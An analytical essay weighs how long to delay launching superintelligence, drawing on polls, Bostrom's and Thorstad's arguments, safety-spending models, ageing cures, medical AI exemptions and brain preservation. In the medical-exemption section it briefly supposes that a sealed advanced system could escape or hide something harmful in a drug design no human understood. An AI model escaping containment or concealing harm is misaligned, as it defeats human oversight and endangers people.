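### What people say when asked

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six rich countries for Politico in September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45% to 51% in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue for the sake of significant benefits. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the United States, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know, according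 to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

None of these countries has a solid majority for going ahead, but only about half of respondents support a pause. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll that month in which more than two-thirds of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

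Many of these opinions may not be firmly held. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of American voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Polling shows some sign of the expected conflict between age groups. Balara (2025) reports that in a Fox News poll of registered voters, those under 30 were more likely to want slower AI development, and those 65 and over were more likely to want it faster. But the reason for speed in that poll was staying ahead of countries like China, which has nothing to do with ageing. Young people also have other reasons to be wary. Gallup (2026) found that they had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, among other things.

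None of these surveys comes close to the informed consent Häggström wants. Public First found in another survey that 44% of Americans didn't know leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and only 23% thought it was a good idea to try. The pollsters didn't offer people a much longer life or tell them what chance of extinction they would be accepting in return, so we can't infer from the polls whether the public would take Bostrom's gamble at a 1% risk, let alone 20%. A solid majority of humanity would also have to come mostly from Asia and Africa, where none of these pollsters asked anyone.

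## What changes when people not yet born count

If humanity survives for a long time, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, and counting them changes the case for haste more than any adjustment to death rates or discount rates. Bostrom made the best-known argument for counting them 23 years before his paper on when to launch superintelligence.

### What a second's delay would cost

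Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that it has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars and that ten billion people could live around each, so it could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for about a century, each century of delay in settling those stars would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second.

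The less cautious estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. Bostrom estimates that very advanced technology could get 10⁴² operations a second from one star, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so a one-second delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though the argument so far seems overwhelmingly to favour speed. Delay loses only the early part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last one billion, starting it ten million years late would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore says that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and that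 a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

He thinks people who aren't utilitarians should mostly agree, even if they value friendship, character or art as well as happiness. The argument requires only that each good life adds value, however many others there are, and that lives far in the future don't count for much less than present ones. This argument became part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

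### The same trade-off with different people in it

*Astronomical Waste* also contains an early version of the 2026 argument. Bostrom asks what someone who cares only about people already alive should do. If none of those people will live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a loss he compares to the harm done by world poverty and disease. But if a cure for ageing might let some of them live that long, they have to survive until it arrives. He says someone with this view should put more emphasis on speed, and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

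Häggström finds the 2026 paper's exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom hasn't abandoned the impersonal point of view, though. He had planned to analyse the timing from that point of view as well, but left this out to keep the paper from growing, and warned that he might never get round to it.

The two papers disagree mainly because they count different people. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of extinction. On the person-affecting view, with the corrected death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about half a percentage point. On the 2003 paper's reasoning, a cut of one chance in a billion would be enough, which is about five million times smaller. None of this difference comes from a disagreement about AI or medicine.

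On the impersonal view, it still isn't best to wait forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. That risk is the downside of delay in Binder's model.

### Next year's children

About 130 million children will be born next year. Counting only people alive today leaves them out, along with everyone else born before the launch. If the launch were ten years away, it would endanger more than a billion children whose interests had played no part in choosing the date.

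The group of existing people also changes as those children are born. Most of them have many decades ahead and little to gain from an early launch, so someone who recalculated the best launch date every year would keep moving it back. If newborns are added to the count each year, keeping the average death rate near today's 0.76%, the best wait in the earlier model rises from 8 years to about 11 if the risk starts at 20%, and from 15 to about 20 if it starts at 50%.

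Including everyone who will be alive on launch day would be easy. People further in the future are harder to include, because almost any large decision changes who they will be. If a couple conceive a child a month later than they would have, a different sperm fertilises a different egg and a different person is born. A policy that changes where people work and whom they meet will eventually change who makes up the whole population.

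Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste at a cheap site, and in 2300 the waste leaks and gives people painful illnesses, though their lives are still worth living. If the government had chosen the safe site, other people would have been born instead. So nobody in 2300 is worse off than they would have been, and on a strict person-affecting view the leak gives the government no reason to choose the safe site. Bostrom accepts this implication in a footnote. His 2003 version of the view officially counts future people, but he says in practice our choices leave hardly any of them better or worse off.

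Most people would say the government did something wrong. They would say the same about a superintelligence that made everyone now alive ageless and left everyone born after 2100 under a miserable dictatorship. This is a strong reason to reject the view that only existing people count. But it doesn't follow that we should create as many happy people as possible, because someone could care that future people have good lives without caring how many there are.

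### Whether an empty future is a loss

The leak makes people ill, whereas extinction leaves nobody to have a bad life. Torres (2025) therefore distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that the process involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad that nobody exists afterwards.

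These views differ most clearly about a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in that. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". That seems far too harsh on people who don't want children, but many of us would still feel that something of great value had been lost, even if nobody had been wronged.

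Torres describes reasons for minding the loss that don't depend on counting future lives. One is that people would leave great projects unfinished, including a complete scientific theory of the universe. Another is that humans may be the only beings anywhere who can choose to act rightly. These reasons make humanity's survival important, but not 10²³ times as important as the life of anyone now alive.

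People who hold an equivalence view don't have to accept Bostrom's gamble, either. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people early and against their will, and they could regard that as a terrible wrong whether or not anyone would have lived afterwards.

### How long humanity can expect to last

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better, but he disputes the estimates of how many such lives there will be.

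Thorstad considers a later example from Bostrom, in which Earth has a population of a billion for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, so cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives on average. Thorstad replies that this cut is much larger than it sounds, because to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20% a century, and nothing we do now is likely to control the risk a million years from now.

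He adds that people who survive one catastrophe may die in the next. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would last about four more centuries on average, and the 10¹⁶ future lives would shrink to about four billion. Low birth rates could also shrink the population. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which, if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. (A cure for ageing would upset that projection.)

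These criticisms greatly reduce the delay that safety could justify. Bostrom's figure of ten million years is 1% of the billion years he hopes humanity will last. By the same reasoning, if the risk of extinction were a constant 0.1% a century, humanity could expect about 100,000 more years, and cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of roughly 1,000 years. At 1% a century it would be worth about 100 years, and at 20%, four or five. The person-affecting view already justifies about two years. So if the distant future is as dangerous as the pessimists fear, counting the people who might live in it makes much less difference to how long a delay is justified.

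But a risk that high would also reduce how much people now alive could gain. A person who had stopped ageing but faced a 20% risk of human extinction every century could expect to live about 340 years, rather than 1,400. Anyone who uses Thorstad's figures to give the far future less weight also has to accept a much weaker case for haste.

The size of the stakes depends on whether the danger would last. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and will probably have a long life if she survives, while the other faces it for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a great deal on protection. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she may as well enjoy the time she has.

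If humanity is in the position of the first person, Thorstad agrees that safety could be enormously valuable. In his example, the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth as much as 16 extra centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, the same cut would be worth only a tenth of a century. He doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe quickly enough.

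In a footnote, though, he leaves out the possibility that AI will do so, which is the most relevant one here. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent wars and engineered plagues for a very long time. If it could, the launch would be by far the largest remaining danger, and getting it right would be worth a long wait. His criticism is much stronger if humanity would still be in serious danger after a successful launch.

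Nobody knows whether humanity's future will be long or short, but the long possibilities dominate the average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either way about humanity lasting a billion years. Even a 1% chance of that adds ten million years to the average, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 100,000 years. We could call the stakes small only if we were extremely confident that humanity's future will be short, though Thorstad is right that people have quoted the largest numbers too casually.

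### When present deaths become a rounding error

The impersonal view has an ugly implication of its own. If each second of delay in settling space loses ten trillion possible lives, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people now alive would in themselves matter less than a delay of a thousandth of a second. Withholding a cure for ageing for 200 years would lead to more than eight billion deaths, yet on Bostrom's 2003 figures it would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in five million.

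Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and it would be hard even to tell whether the risk had gone up or down. A pause in AI development might give researchers time to make the technology safe, but Bostrom thinks it could also backfire in many ways, such as by moving the work into secret military laboratories. If such tiny changes can outweigh billions of deaths, a government can justify almost any sacrifice with a speculative story about the far future.

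This is a good reason to ignore very small estimated effects. It is a much weaker objection to a delay when researchers have good grounds to think it would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, because a change that large also matters greatly to people alive today.

### Giving some weight to both

Most people probably care both about those now alive and about humanity's future. These concerns are hard to combine by simply adding them up, because there could be so many future lives that they would far outweigh present ones even if each counted for only a hundredth as much. A view that gives weight to both therefore needs a limit on how much future lives can count in total.

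One way to set a limit is to compare the loss of humanity's future with the loss of the long lives that living people would have after a successful launch. If the two losses are equally bad, extinction is twice as bad as it would be if only the living counted, while deaths during a delay are no worse. A year's delay then needs to reduce the risk by only about half as much to be worthwhile.

The table shows how the best wait changes with the weight given to the future. It uses the corrected death rate and assumes that safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, that later years of life count in full, and that other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until the launch.

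| Value of humanity's future, compared with the lives of everyone now alive | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Risk at that launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 9% | 14 years | 11% |
| Equal | 12 years | 6% | 19 years | 7% |
| Ten times as great | 22 years | 2% | 30 years | 2% |
| So great that nothing else matters | 29 years | 1% | 38 years | 1% |

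Someone who gives the two equal weight would wait about four or five years longer than someone who counts only the living. That is a modest difference for such a large change in moral outlook. Many more people die during the longer waits. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting 22 years instead of 8 means that about 1.3 billion more of the people now alive die before the launch, but it lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone from 9% to 2%. The extra wait is worth it if the future matters ten times as much as the living, but not if only the living count.

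The views differ much more when safety research is slow. If the risk started at 20% and fell by only 1% a year, people who counted only the living would launch immediately, while people who cared only about humanity's future would wait almost 80 years.

### Why the living might need a future

People who count only the living may still have to take humanity's future into account, because the living care about it. The title of Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) refers to the lives of other people after our own deaths. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He expects that few people would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead.

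He also thinks that much of what people do would seem pointless. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and even if researchers found one tomorrow, it would help patients for only a short time before the asteroid hit. The same goes for reforming an institution or protecting a forest.

The asteroid is horrifying partly because it would kill the people we love. In Scheffler's other example, nobody dies early, but humanity becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, and nobody is born. Scheffler still predicts widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". He concludes that our confidence that other people will live after us does more to make our activities matter than any belief that we ourselves will live on after death.

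Scheffler admits that these are guesses about how people would react, and he doesn't claim that everyone would react the same way. Some people might go on enjoying their friends, gardens and music. In a review of his later book on future generations, the philosopher Hilary Greaves doubts that it is healthy to need posterity to feel that one's life is worthwhile. She also thinks it would be somewhat grotesque to protect the happiness of quadrillions of people mainly so we can feel better about our own lives. Scheffler rejects that reading and says future people matter to us for more than selfish reasons.

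A failed launch would kill everyone at once, so nobody would live through years of despair. But Scheffler points out that people who dread the asteroid are upset about the destruction itself, not just their own distress. If it is bad for people when what they care about most is destroyed, extinction harms the living beyond the years of life they lose. Bostrom's 2026 models don't include that harm.

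Ending ageing would make people less dependent on later generations. A cancer researcher who expected to live for centuries could hope to see a cure and meet the patients it saved. Even if no more children were born, people now alive could go on reading each other's books for a thousand years. They might still want new people in the world, but they would need them for fewer of their projects.

### Longevity research as a rival cause

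A donor who wants to prevent deaths could pay for research on ageing or on AI safety. If ageing kills about 113,000 people each day, bringing a cure forward by a year would save about 41 million lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million existing people on average. If only the living count, and everyone saved would live equally long, bringing the cure forward by a year would do about as much good as lowering extinction risk by half a percentage point.

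If future people also count in full, reducing extinction risk is far more important than curing ageing, unless a cure would itself make humanity's future safer or better. On a mixed view, which limits how much humanity's future counts, the answer depends on that limit. If humanity's future is worth ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, a year's progress on ageing is worth only as much as cutting extinction risk by about a twentieth of a percentage point.

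These comparisons leave out what the progress would cost. Thorstad's benchmark is that the best global health charities save a year of life for $100. Suppose a cure gave each of the 113,000 people who would have died on a given day just 20 more healthy years. By that benchmark, bringing the cure forward by one day would be worth about $226 million. Nobody knows whether that much money would be enough to do it, or how much safety research it would take to lower risk by a percentage point.

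The comparison is harder because it depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrived in ten years and produced a cure for ageing ten years later, a separate longevity project that would have succeeded in forty years might save nobody. Longevity research would do much more good if AI progress turned out to be slow, or if governments paused it. Safety research is most useful if dangerous AI is coming soon. A donor who is unsure how quickly AI will advance therefore has a reason to support both.

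### Whether long-lived people would care more about the future

Ending ageing might also make people more careful with the world. With a 0.07% yearly risk of death, a healthy 30-year-old would have a 93% chance of living another century, and could no longer leave rising seas or badly designed AI to later generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom suggests that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the resources of other stars, and that even a 1% chance of this could give them an enormous stake in humanity's survival.

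Whether people would feel that stake depends on how much they care about their own later years. For someone who counts every year equally, 93% of the value of a 1,400-year life expectancy comes after the first century. That share falls to about 5% at a discount rate of 3%, and to about 9% if people's connection to their future selves halves every 30 years, as in the earlier illustration of McMahan's account. So people who expect to live very long lives might still think mostly about the next few decades.

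Caring more wouldn't necessarily lead them to do more, either. Safety protects even those who don't contribute to it, and Thorstad notes that even large countries would rather leave the work to others. Longer lives wouldn't remove that temptation. Many people also care about the next century because of their children and grandchildren, and a world with very few births would have fewer parents of young children.

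Nobody can yet test directly whether expecting to live for centuries would make people more careful, because nobody has good reason to expect it. The best evidence comes from ordinary lifespans, and it is weak. Global life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, yet many of the people who worry about existential risk think the world still spends far too little on preventing it. But the number of years adults could expect to have left grew much less, because much of the gain came from fewer deaths in childhood. Young voters in the Fox News poll were more cautious, as we would expect if having more years ahead makes people careful, but they also had their jobs to worry about.

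## Spending on safety and making delay less costly

The longer people could live after a successful launch, the more they have to lose from a failed one. If success would give each person 1,400 more years, lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would add an average of 14 years of life per person. If people had only the 40 years they can expect now, the same reduction would add less than five months.

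Longer lives after a successful launch also make speed more valuable, by about the same factor as safety. With today's death rate, a 20% launch risk and 1,400 years of life if the launch succeeds, launching a year earlier is worth about seven and a half years per person, the same as cutting the risk by half a percentage point. If success brought 14,000 years instead, speed and safety would both be worth roughly ten times as much, and launching a year earlier would still be worth only as much as cutting the risk by about 0.6 points. The hope of a very long life is therefore a reason to care more about the whole decision, but hardly a reason to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

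People who care less about later years have less at stake, whether or not ageing ends. At a 3% discount rate, a percentage point of risk is equivalent to about four months of undiscounted life if ageing ends, and about two months if it doesn't.

### Care that costs money instead of time

People die during each year of delay, but hiring more safety researchers, paying outsiders to test a system or guarding it against theft need not delay the launch. A person who wants superintelligence as soon as possible therefore has a strong reason to support spending on safety. In Bostrom's original timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, cutting the remaining risk by 50% a year instead of 10% shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 3.4%.

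The two kinds of care overlap somewhat, because safety research uses chips and good engineers that could otherwise help build stronger models. Gilson (2026), in an account for Stanford of the economist Charles Jones's work, says that paying for safety research means diverting money from the AI race. But a government could raise the money elsewhere and train new researchers, which would slow AI down very little.

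### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response, as people cut back on economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody worked out that 4% was the right amount. People also stayed at home partly to protect themselves, whereas money for AI safety protects everyone, including those who don't pay.

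His main argument uses the value that American government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, that comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. The right amount to spend then depends on how much the money reduces the risk.

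In his main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

Jones finds that the best policy for people who care only about themselves is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it is 29.5%. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third, it was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

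The 15.8% looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending that share of income for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of income and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. After allowing for the ten years that will have passed, Jones values the rest of a person's life at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending, although people would pay for ten.

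If all ten years are counted, the best level of spending is zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk, and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. So his conclusion that people should spend several per cent of GDP still holds for anyone who accepts those estimates, but not at the 1% risk in his main case.

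Longer lives would also strengthen the case for spending on safety. Jones values a life of roughly today's length, but at his discount rate of 1% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth at least three times as much as one of 40. That higher value would justify spending a few per cent of GDP even if the risk were only 1%.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how much safety spending reduces risk, which is a guess. On Jones's assumptions, the first billion dollars would lower the risk by only about one chance in eight million. The first billion would probably do much better than that, since researchers could start with the most promising work, while the trillionth dollar might do much worse. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), puts 1% of American GDP at about $290 billion a year and argues that actual spending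 is more than a thousand times too low. Even if Jones's figures are ten times too high, the gap would still be very large.

A sudden thousandfold increase in safety spending would mostly be wasted, because there aren't enough trained people to spend it well. Companies also have little reason to pay for safety research themselves, since most of the people they put at risk are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund this research. The tax would also slow AI down a little.

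### Medicine that arrives before superintelligence

Anything that keeps people alive in the meantime reduces the harm of waiting. Bostrom considers a case in which death rates fall to 0.07% a year as soon as the dangerous system exists but before anyone launches it. He uses the scenario described earlier, in which safety research advances very fast for the first 1.3 years and then slows. He assumes that life becomes twice as good after a successful launch and that extra years have diminishing value.

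The table gives the best pause under different death rates. The second row is a recalculation with Bostrom's method, and the other figures are his.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |
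| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom finds that early medicine lengthens the best pause, "but not dramatically so", because most of the safety gains come early and because people are impatient. With ordinary death rates, each year of waiting reduces the value of the life after the launch by about 5.5%, of which 2.5% is the chance of dying first and 3% is the discount. Medicine removes nearly all of the risk of dying but doesn't change the discount, so each year of waiting still reduces that value by about 3.1%. At a 1.5% discount rate, medicine cuts the yearly loss from 4% to about 1.6%, which makes it worth waiting much longer for small improvements in safety.

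A lower discount rate by itself hardly lengthens the wait, as the second row shows. The long waits occur when people are patient and also expect to stay alive.

Bostrom thinks a 50-year wait for superintelligence might make sense even before the medicine exists, if doctors were confident that within five years they could cut age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait the 50 years at about the same risk of dying as they face over 9.5 years today, because the last 45 years would carry only as much risk as 4.5 years do now. The forecast would have to be reliable, though, because if the treatment failed, most of the people who had waited 50 years would be dead.

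If life-extending medicine arrived before superintelligence, people would also have less to gain from a launch. Suppose a launch would give them 1,400 years of life, twice as good as life now. Without discounting future years, it would be worth up to a 98.6% risk of extinction if they could otherwise expect only 40 more years, but at most a 50% risk if medicine already let them expect 1,400. If they already expected 1,400 years and the launch made life no better, no risk would be worth taking.

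Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly just before a launch, since trials and distribution take years. He thinks a dramatic change is more likely to be a rise, because AI slightly weaker than superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or start a major war. The last row of the table shows how a doubled death rate would shorten the pause. He considers major medical advances before superintelligence more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. That seems right, and it means such advances would help least if superintelligence is close, which is when people worry most about haste.

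### Letting medical AI continue during a pause

A pause on advanced AI could exempt medical research. This would partly answer the complaint that pausing kills people, and voters might accept such a pause more readily than a complete one. If biologists could keep using AI, a cure for ageing might come during the pause or soon after it.

The main objection is that research on medical AI also advances general AI. A better way to train a model on protein data may work just as well on computer code, and more powerful chips will run both kinds of model. Companies would also have a strong incentive to call their products medical. A laboratory could train a general AI scientist, give it some cancer research to do, and apply for the exemption.

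The exemption could instead depend on what a system can do. For example, the law could permit models trained only on biological data, with a limit on computing power, and let hospitals and laboratories keep using existing general models. Nobody could train a stronger general model, whatever its purpose. These rules would be safer and easier to enforce, but they would speed up a cure less because they would exclude the kind of AI that Amodei thinks medicine needs, one that can do a biologist's whole job.

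Bostrom also mentions that people could put a very advanced system to specialised use without fully deploying it. A company might keep the system in a sealed laboratory and let it work only on drug design. That could give doctors most of what they want, but the system could escape, or hide something harmful in a design that no human understood.

The more time the exemption saves, the more of this danger is worth accepting. In the earlier comparison of longevity and safety research, which counted only people alive today, getting a cure a year sooner was worth about half a percentage point of extinction risk. On that basis, an exemption that brought the cure forward by five years would be worth having if it added less than 2.5 percentage points of risk. A narrow exemption could probably stay below that limit, but one that let companies go on building general AI could easily exceed it.

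### Preserving the people who die during the wait

Bostrom's models treat every death before the launch as final. Brain preservation might make some of those deaths reversible. If s is the share of dying people who have their brains preserved, and v is the chance that each of them will be revived after a successful launch, the number of lives lost to a delay falls to

deaths × (1 − s × v)

About 62 million people now alive will die in the next year. If half of them were preserved and each preserved person had a one-in-four chance of revival, a year's delay would do as much harm as 54 million permanent deaths. The delay would then have to lower a 20% launch risk by about 0.46 percentage points to be justified, instead of 0.54 without preservation.

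Preservation matters more to an old person who has arranged it, because for her s is close to one. Without preservation, the 80-year-old from the earlier example would launch immediately at a risk of 20%. If safety research cut that risk by 10% a year, she would wait only if she thought preservation gave her at least a 45% chance of coming back.

#### What the evidence supports

The case for preservation depends on where the brain stores memories. If long-term memories needed constant electrical activity, they would vanish at death, but they seem to survive a complete halt. *Structural brain preservation* points to operations in which surgeons cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Some avalanche victims have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. These people were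 cold for hours at most, and nobody had replaced their blood with chemicals, so their recovery doesn't show that memories can survive storage.

*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which nematodes still showed a learned behaviour after scientists froze and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and no other group has repeated it. A nematode has about 300 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, so the result shows only that a memory can survive freezing in a very simple animal.

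The best human evidence so far concerns structure. In February 2026, the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published a study of a brain that the scientist L. Stephen Coles had donated for research. According to Sözcü's *Beyni 12 yıl boyunca -146°C'de dondurulmuş halde kaldı*, the brain had spent years at −146°C, and when Fahy warmed and rehydrated samples, many cells regained much of their earlier shape. The newspaper adds that experts don't take this as a sign that memory or consciousness could return.

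In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but most answers clustered around 10% or 75%, which suggests two camps with different theories of memory. Only about one in thirteen of the scientists contacted took part, and those interested in preservation may have been more likely to reply.

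American doctors were less hopeful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a survey of 334 of them, in which the median estimate was 25.5% and 47% thought revival implausible. The question described a patient whose preservation began within minutes and whose brain was intact down to the connections between its cells. One of the researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so the team has an interest in the subject.

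Both percentages describe whether the information would survive an excellent procedure, not whether the patient would be revived. Real procedures are often worse, because the law requires staff to wait until the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, by which time blood clots can block the chemicals from reaching the brain. If the information has a 25% chance of surviving a good procedure, half of all procedures are good, and there is a 50% chance that the storage lasts and someone eventually revives the patient, then the overall chance of revival is about 6%. At those odds, preservation would hardly change when the 80-year-old wanted to launch.

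One cheap improvement would be to give dying patients a drug against clotting, which 71% of the doctors thought the law should allow. Fewer (44%) would let staff begin the procedure while the patient's heart was still beating, if the patient was unconscious and had chosen an assisted death, and 29% would not.

#### Price and take-up

Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists $45,000 for preserving a brain with chemicals, or $100,000 with the rest of the body. Most of the basic service's cost is for getting a team to the patient quickly. At $45,000 each, preserving everyone who died in a year would cost about $2.8 trillion, between 2% and 3% of the world economy. Hospitals that preserved people routinely could presumably do it for much less, because the staff would already be there.

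So few people use preservation that it currently makes no real difference to the harm from delaying AI. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that organisations have preserved several hundred people worldwide and that several thousand more have signed up.

The low take-up is also a problem for the argument that people should accept a large risk for a very long life. Given a 5% chance of revival and 1,400 more years of life if it works, $45,000 would buy 70 expected years, yet millions of people who could afford it don't buy it. Many have never considered it, and others think the chance is far below 5%. But some probably want extra centuries much less than Bostrom's simplest model implies.

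Thau (2020) argues that governments should consider paying for cryonics or encouraging it, so that it isn't available only to people with money. Thau thinks objections about cost and population can be overcome. The most serious one, in Thau's view, is that a preserved person can't choose who revives them, or refuse to be revived if the world has fallen under a cruel government.

A public preservation programme would also have to compete with other ways of saving lives. At a 5% chance of revival, each person revived would cost $900,000, or about $640 for each of their 1,400 extra years. That is more than six times Thorstad's benchmark of $100 a year for the best global health charities. Safety research might do better still. If a billion dollars could lower extinction risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 820,000 people on average, at about $1,200 each. Nobody knows whether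 it could. Either way, preservation would have to become much cheaper or more reliable to compete.

#### Why the preserved would want to wait

Even a modest chance of revival makes dying during a pause less like dying in a launch that kills everyone. Someone who dies during a pause might later be revived, if people who can do it still exist. A launch that killed everyone would end that chance for the dead as well as the living. If the world preserved everyone who died over ten years, and a quarter of them could be revived, such a launch would take away about 155 million future lives in addition to those of the people then alive.

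Preserved people would also be very patient. An 80-year-old has reason to hurry only while she is alive. Once she is in storage, the main danger to her is that the storage fails, perhaps because the company goes bankrupt or a war cuts off its supplies. Suppose that happens to 0.5% of patients a year, and safety research again lowers a 20% launch risk by a tenth each year. Just before her death she would have wanted an immediate launch, but once she was preserved it would be in her interest to wait another 14 years, until the risk was below 5%.

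This weakens the case for haste in proportion to the chance that preservation works, and that chance is close to zero for most people today. It does not support a permanent ban. Recreating a human brain in a computer is one possible route to revival, and the neuroscientists' median guess was that this would first be possible around 2125. If that work needs superintelligence, people in storage could still be revived after a long delay, but not if superintelligence is never built.

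## How the hope of escaping death affects the people who build AI

Some people believe that death is terrible, that technology could end it, and that superintelligence is the best chance of doing so in time to save them and their families. These beliefs give them a motive to build superintelligence quickly. If many AI developers think this way, the hope of escaping death could affect how fast they work and how honestly they judge the danger.

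### Whether the hope is a reason to hurry

The four beliefs lead to haste only when a person holds them together. A woman who thinks death is terrible but incurable doesn't expect faster AI to save her, and one who expects biologists to cure ageing before she is 70 can wait for them.

Even all four may not be enough for the people in charge, because Amodei and Altman are only in their early forties. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare age groups, a 40-year-old who cared only about her own life would wait 12 years if the launch risk started at 20%. She would launch immediately only if she thought the risk was already below about 2%.

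Concern for her parents could affect her decision more than the prospect of her own death. If she valued her 80-year-old mother's life as much as her own, she would launch almost at once, even at a 20% risk. If she also valued a ten-year-old son's life equally, she would wait about two and a half years.

The hope could also distort her estimate of the danger. Suppose the risk is really 20%, but she wants the cure so badly that she persuades herself it is 2%. She launches now and has an 80% chance of surviving, when waiting 12 years would have given her an 89% chance of living to benefit from the launch. Someone who wants to live for centuries has a strong reason to be careful, but wishful thinking could stop her from seeing it.

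### What people in AI have said and done

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Yet he calls for slower progress. He thinks even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

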